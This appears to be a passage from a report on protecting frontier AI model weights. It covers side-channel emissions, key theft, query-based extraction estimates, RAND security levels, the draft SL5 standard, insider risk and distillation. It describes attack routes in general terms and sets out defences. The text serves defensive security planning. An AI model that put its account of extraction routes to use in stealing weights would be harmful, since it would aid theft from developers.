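According to RAND, many people think a side channel can't feasibly leak a full set of weights, because the weights are so large and the signals carry so little information. RAND worries more about leaked encryption keys, because labs encrypt stored weights and a thief who has the encrypted file needs only the key to read it.

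A strong encryption key has 256 bits, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, about 11 billion times as many. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost about $3,000.

Some keys also produce unusually clear signals. RSA, a common encryption method, raises one number to the power of another by a series of squarings and multiplications. In older implementations the two operations draw different amounts of power, so an observer can read the key from their order. Weights don't produce this kind of signal, because a chip performs the same operation whatever the weight's value.

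The thief would still have to get the encrypted file, so listening to a chip would be one step in a larger break-in. But it is worth guarding against even if nobody ever reads a model's weights from the chip's emissions.

### Why RAND's lead researcher won't rule out extraction

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues against complacency in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. Some experts had told Nevo's team that extracting a whole model through queries was mathematically impossible. Nobody can work out 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers. Nevo accepts the logic but thinks a thief might need far fewer than 10 trillion bits:

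- Models often work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. That leaves 2.5 trillion bits.
- Many frontier models contain several "experts", sub-networks that handle different inputs. If there are eight and the thief needs only one, that leaves about 310 billion bits.
- ChatGPT was producing at least 100 billion bits of answers a day. A thief behind a tenth of that traffic would collect 310 billion bits in about a month.

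The second step makes theft look easier than it is, because the experts in such a model usually share its other layers and can't run without them. The calculation also only removes one argument that extraction is impossible, and doesn't provide a method for doing it.

Real copying campaigns have since reached roughly this scale. Nevo's figures assume about 1,000 bits per answer. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would come to about 150 billion bits, half of what Nevo's thief needs. So the volume of answers is no longer an obvious barrier, but finding a method still is, because nobody has published a way to turn a commercial model's answers into weights beyond the last layer.

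Nevo also draws on the history of code-breaking. Early digital mobile phones protected their secret keys with a function meant to make this kind of extraction impossible. The first attacks needed 50,000 to 70,000 queries, and later ones needed eight. Neural networks have no such protection, because their designers weren't trying to hide the weights. But Nevo concedes that a phone's key is tiny compared with a model.

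The best reason for caution is that states keep their methods secret. Several countries knew how to spy on electronic emissions around the time of the Second World War, four decades before the first unclassified paper on it in 1985. RAND gives a similar example from cryptography. IBM had discovered a powerful code-breaking technique by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it, but academics didn't find it until the late 1980s. The published record of attacks on AI chips may therefore be years behind what some governments can do.

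### The first draft of an SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, is the first attempt at a standard for that level. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

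The draft puts a lab's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, the weights stay in even more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and signed can run there.

To limit emissions, Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding for the rooms and power conditioning that keeps anyone from learning about the computation from the power lines. Racks that handle protected weights get their own shielded enclosures. The rules also ban wireless devices and windows, except where safety codes require them. These rules are based partly on US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

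The chips must resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, including in the cores that do the calculations. They must also encrypt everything they send to one another. Encryption wouldn't necessarily hide how much data passes between chips or when, so some of the traffic patterns described in *NVBleed* might remain visible. But at SL5, no outsider should be running programs on the same machines.

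In case the other defences fail, the draft also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so a thief inside would need an impractically long time to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a number, but RAND's SL4 has a similar limit of about 5% of the model's size per year. At that rate, sending out the whole model would take 20 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would shorten this to two years. By then the model would probably be worth little, since open models have recently trailed closed ones by months.

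A bandwidth limit works against any method that sends the weights out over the network, including methods nobody has thought of. It doesn't affect radio signals, which don't use the network. Shielding and bandwidth limits therefore protect against different kinds of theft, and a lab that expects a top-priority state operation has reason to want both.

The draft leaves open how strongly racks must block radio waves and whether Weight Enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. The answers could greatly affect the cost. Chips with the required security features may also not arrive in time, because manufacturers need years to develop them.

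### How secure are the labs now?

Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tie stricter security to more capable models. RAND noted in 2024 that such policies hadn't yet defined concrete plans for security measures. Nevo said the same year that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. Labs may have improved a lot since then.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement shows interest in the goal but doesn't commit either company to it. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests its members don't expect any lab to reach SL5 sooner.

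Outsiders would also find it hard to assess a lab's claim to have reached a given security level. RAND presents its lists as benchmarks, not an enforced standard, so two companies could both claim SL3 and mean different things. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief could certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether that would provide meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

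### Know-how is harder to protect

All of this protects weights, but much of what a lab knows about making models safe is in its documents and its employees' heads.

RAND's second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), deals with this kind of information. It focuses on techniques that make AI systems more efficient or capable. A thief may need only a conversation or a glimpse of a screen to learn one. The same reasoning applies to methods of safety training.

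These techniques are worth stealing because a rival who learned several years' worth of unpublished improvements could save a lot of money. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-level scale for know-how. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may also accidentally reveal something at a conference. The main defence is to divide information so that few people know all of it.

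The lowest two levels are close to ordinary good practice, and most frontier developers may already have many of the measures. The top two are much more disruptive because they require isolated facilities with shielding against emissions, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A lab might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its know-how.

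That choice would leave details of its safety training less protected than the weights. This may be acceptable for general methods, and a lab could protect lists of known failures more strictly without restricting everything its researchers discuss.

Restrictions also hinder safety work. Researchers who can't share findings may miss problems or repeat each other's work, and outside experts can't check methods they aren't allowed to see.

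### What each hardware defence can do

No single defence covers every hardware leak:

| Defence | What it helps against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines for each customer | Programs that spy on their neighbours | Probes, antennas and network timing | Unused capacity |
| Metal shielding | Antennas at a distance | Anyone who can open the device | Construction, especially in existing buildings |
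| Shuffling and masking | Reading weights from power or radio signals | Theft of the weight files | Slower computation |
| Running time that doesn't depend on weights | Learning weights from response times | Architecture, and text in shared prompt caches | More power or slower answers |
| Confidential computing | Other software and staff on the host machine | Physical attacks on current chips; some timing leaks | Special hardware and less freedom to run code |

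Separate machines are easiest for a large lab, which can fill whole servers with its own work. They stop the attacks on Nvidia's partitioned chips because no other customer shares the chip. A small company that needs only a fraction of a chip would pay much more for the same protection.

Shielding costs more, but the simple precautions at SL4 don't replace it. RAND suggests keeping machines away from thin walls, yet ModelSpy worked almost as well through concrete. Distance weakened the attack much more than concrete did, so a lab that controls the space around its racks would get some protection even without metal walls, although better antennas could extend the attack's range.

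Making the running time independent of the weights would close leaks like the one in Intel's AMX unit, though it would use some extra power. But a model with more layers would still take longer to run, so the architecture can affect timing.

Confidential computing had the widest support among RAND's experts. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them before using them, and a thief can steal them then. With confidential computing, the weights are decrypted only inside a protected area of the chip, which also holds the key. That area runs only approved code, which returns the model's answer without releasing the weights.

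Rodriguez and Harris' interview took place soon after the first GPU with this feature appeared, and Nevo didn't consider the feature ready for wide use. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found serious gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor for part of their security, so they aren't fully protected if that processor is compromised. Manufacturers' security guarantees also exclude physical attacks, including those with a probe.

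A compromised server might also get the weights out by combining permitted operations, each of which could be harmless by itself. One proposed fix is to let the chip run only approved sequences of operations. Another is to merge small operations into larger ones that the lab has checked as a whole. Either would make it harder for researchers to try new things.

Confidential computing also doesn't automatically prevent leaks through side channels. The AMX leak worked inside a secure enclave, an older form of confidential computing. If the key exists only inside the chip, the chip becomes a better target for anyone who can measure its emissions. RAND therefore says the protected area should include defences against physical attack.

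### What makes sense at each level

At SL1 and SL2, a lab has no good reason to spend money on shielding or masking. The attackers are amateurs and opportunistic hackers, and even specialists with a probe on the chip have read fewer than 10,000 weights from a GPU. Basic access control would protect the model far better.

SL3 adds insiders, who might be able to get near the machines but would still find it easier to copy the files. RAND's measures at this level seem about right. Unshared machines close off a whole class of leaks, and sweeps for unauthorised devices also find ordinary bugs. (RAND suggests monthly sweeps, which could miss a ten-day recording like the one for *BarraCUDA*, but the attacker would first have to open a server without anyone noticing.)

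At SL4, labs should start to worry about emissions, mainly because a state agency that has already copied an encrypted file could use a side channel to get the key. Separate rooms, a ban on personal devices and careful protection of the hardware that stores keys address this risk. Full shielding of every rack is harder to justify from the published evidence.

The evidence doesn't settle the question at SL5. A state may have better equipment and methods than any university, and it can spend years on one target. However, the standard attack failed on a 21-layer network even in noise-free simulations, so a state would need a new method as well as a better antenna.

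A state might have a new method, and Coqueret and colleagues' combined attack shows how much one can add. Probably no state can read a frontier model's weights this way today, but a lab that wants to defend against SL5 attackers shouldn't rely on that.

RAND's SL2 requires companies to keep weights on servers, so a secret model on a customer's phone or robot can't meet SL2 or any higher level. The owner can open the device, attach a probe and record its signals for months, though ordinary software attacks may be even easier.

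A company that ships such a model should assume that someone will eventually extract it. Shuffling, masking and tamper-resistant chips can delay this. The delay may be enough for a product that will be out of date in two years, but it doesn't justify putting a dangerous model on the device.

### Should labs start building now?

The main argument for acting early is that attacks can improve faster than labs can upgrade their buildings. *Kraken* needed far fewer traces than *BarraCUDA*, which came out less than three years earlier. Thiergart and colleagues began their standard with facilities, chips and staff vetting because a lab can't add these at short notice. If someone published a practical way to read a large model's weights next year, a lab with unshielded data centres might have to choose between moving its models and leaving them exposed.

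This is a good argument for planning new buildings differently. A lab could leave room for shielded racks or shield one part of a site, and start asking chip manufacturers for better protection now. The argument for rebuilding every existing data centre is weaker, because most may never hold a model that needs SL5. Models also lose value quickly, so a lab could move its next model to a safer site and accept some risk for the current one.

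The case against shielding is that security teams have limited time and money, and attackers will use the easiest route. Nevo gives an example of the risk from insiders. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and each has a 98% chance of never leaking them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not, and shielding the building wouldn't change those odds.

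The calculation assumes that employees act independently, and 2% is only an illustration, but it shows why reducing access helps so much. With 20 people, the number RAND allows to make copies at SL3, the chance of a leak falls to about 33%. Requiring several people to approve each copy lowers that chance further, because one dishonest employee can no longer make a copy alone.

Network attacks are also a growing threat, as AI models' success against a hardened test network and the intrusion at Anthropic both showed in late 2026. A lab where hundreds of staff can copy the weights would gain more from restricting that access than from spending its security budget on radio shielding.

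RAND's advice partly reconciles the two positions. It recommends getting one level working well before investing in the next, except for measures that take years. Labs can follow this by putting most of their effort into access, networks and staff while reserving space and ordering hardware for later. The remaining disagreement is about cost, and no public estimate compares the price of shielding a large AI data centre with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

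Experts also disagree about what the higher security levels require. Some told RAND that its SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, shielding might make an attack take more effort without preventing it. That could still be worthwhile, since even a rich state can run only a few such operations at once.

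### Weight security doesn't stop distillation

Even if a lab protected its weights perfectly, customers could still copy many of its model's abilities by training their own models on the model's answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks and recommends blocking suspicious queries at SL3. But most measures at higher levels protect where the weights are stored, not the answers sent to customers. Even the special hardware that RAND imagines for SL5, which would never release the weights, wouldn't prevent the misuse of legitimate access.

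The SL5 draft proposes cutting the network off from the outside to protect a model's outputs, which a rival could use for distillation. This suits a lab that uses its best model internally to automate its own research, the case Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind. A company that wants to sell access to its model can't do this, and has to rely on identity checks, filters and hiding the model's reasoning instead.

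Labs may therefore end up keeping their most capable models internal, where the main danger is theft, and selling weaker versions, which are mainly at risk of distillation. Radio shielding makes most sense for the internal models. It would not protect the models on sale from distillation, which companies have already reported.
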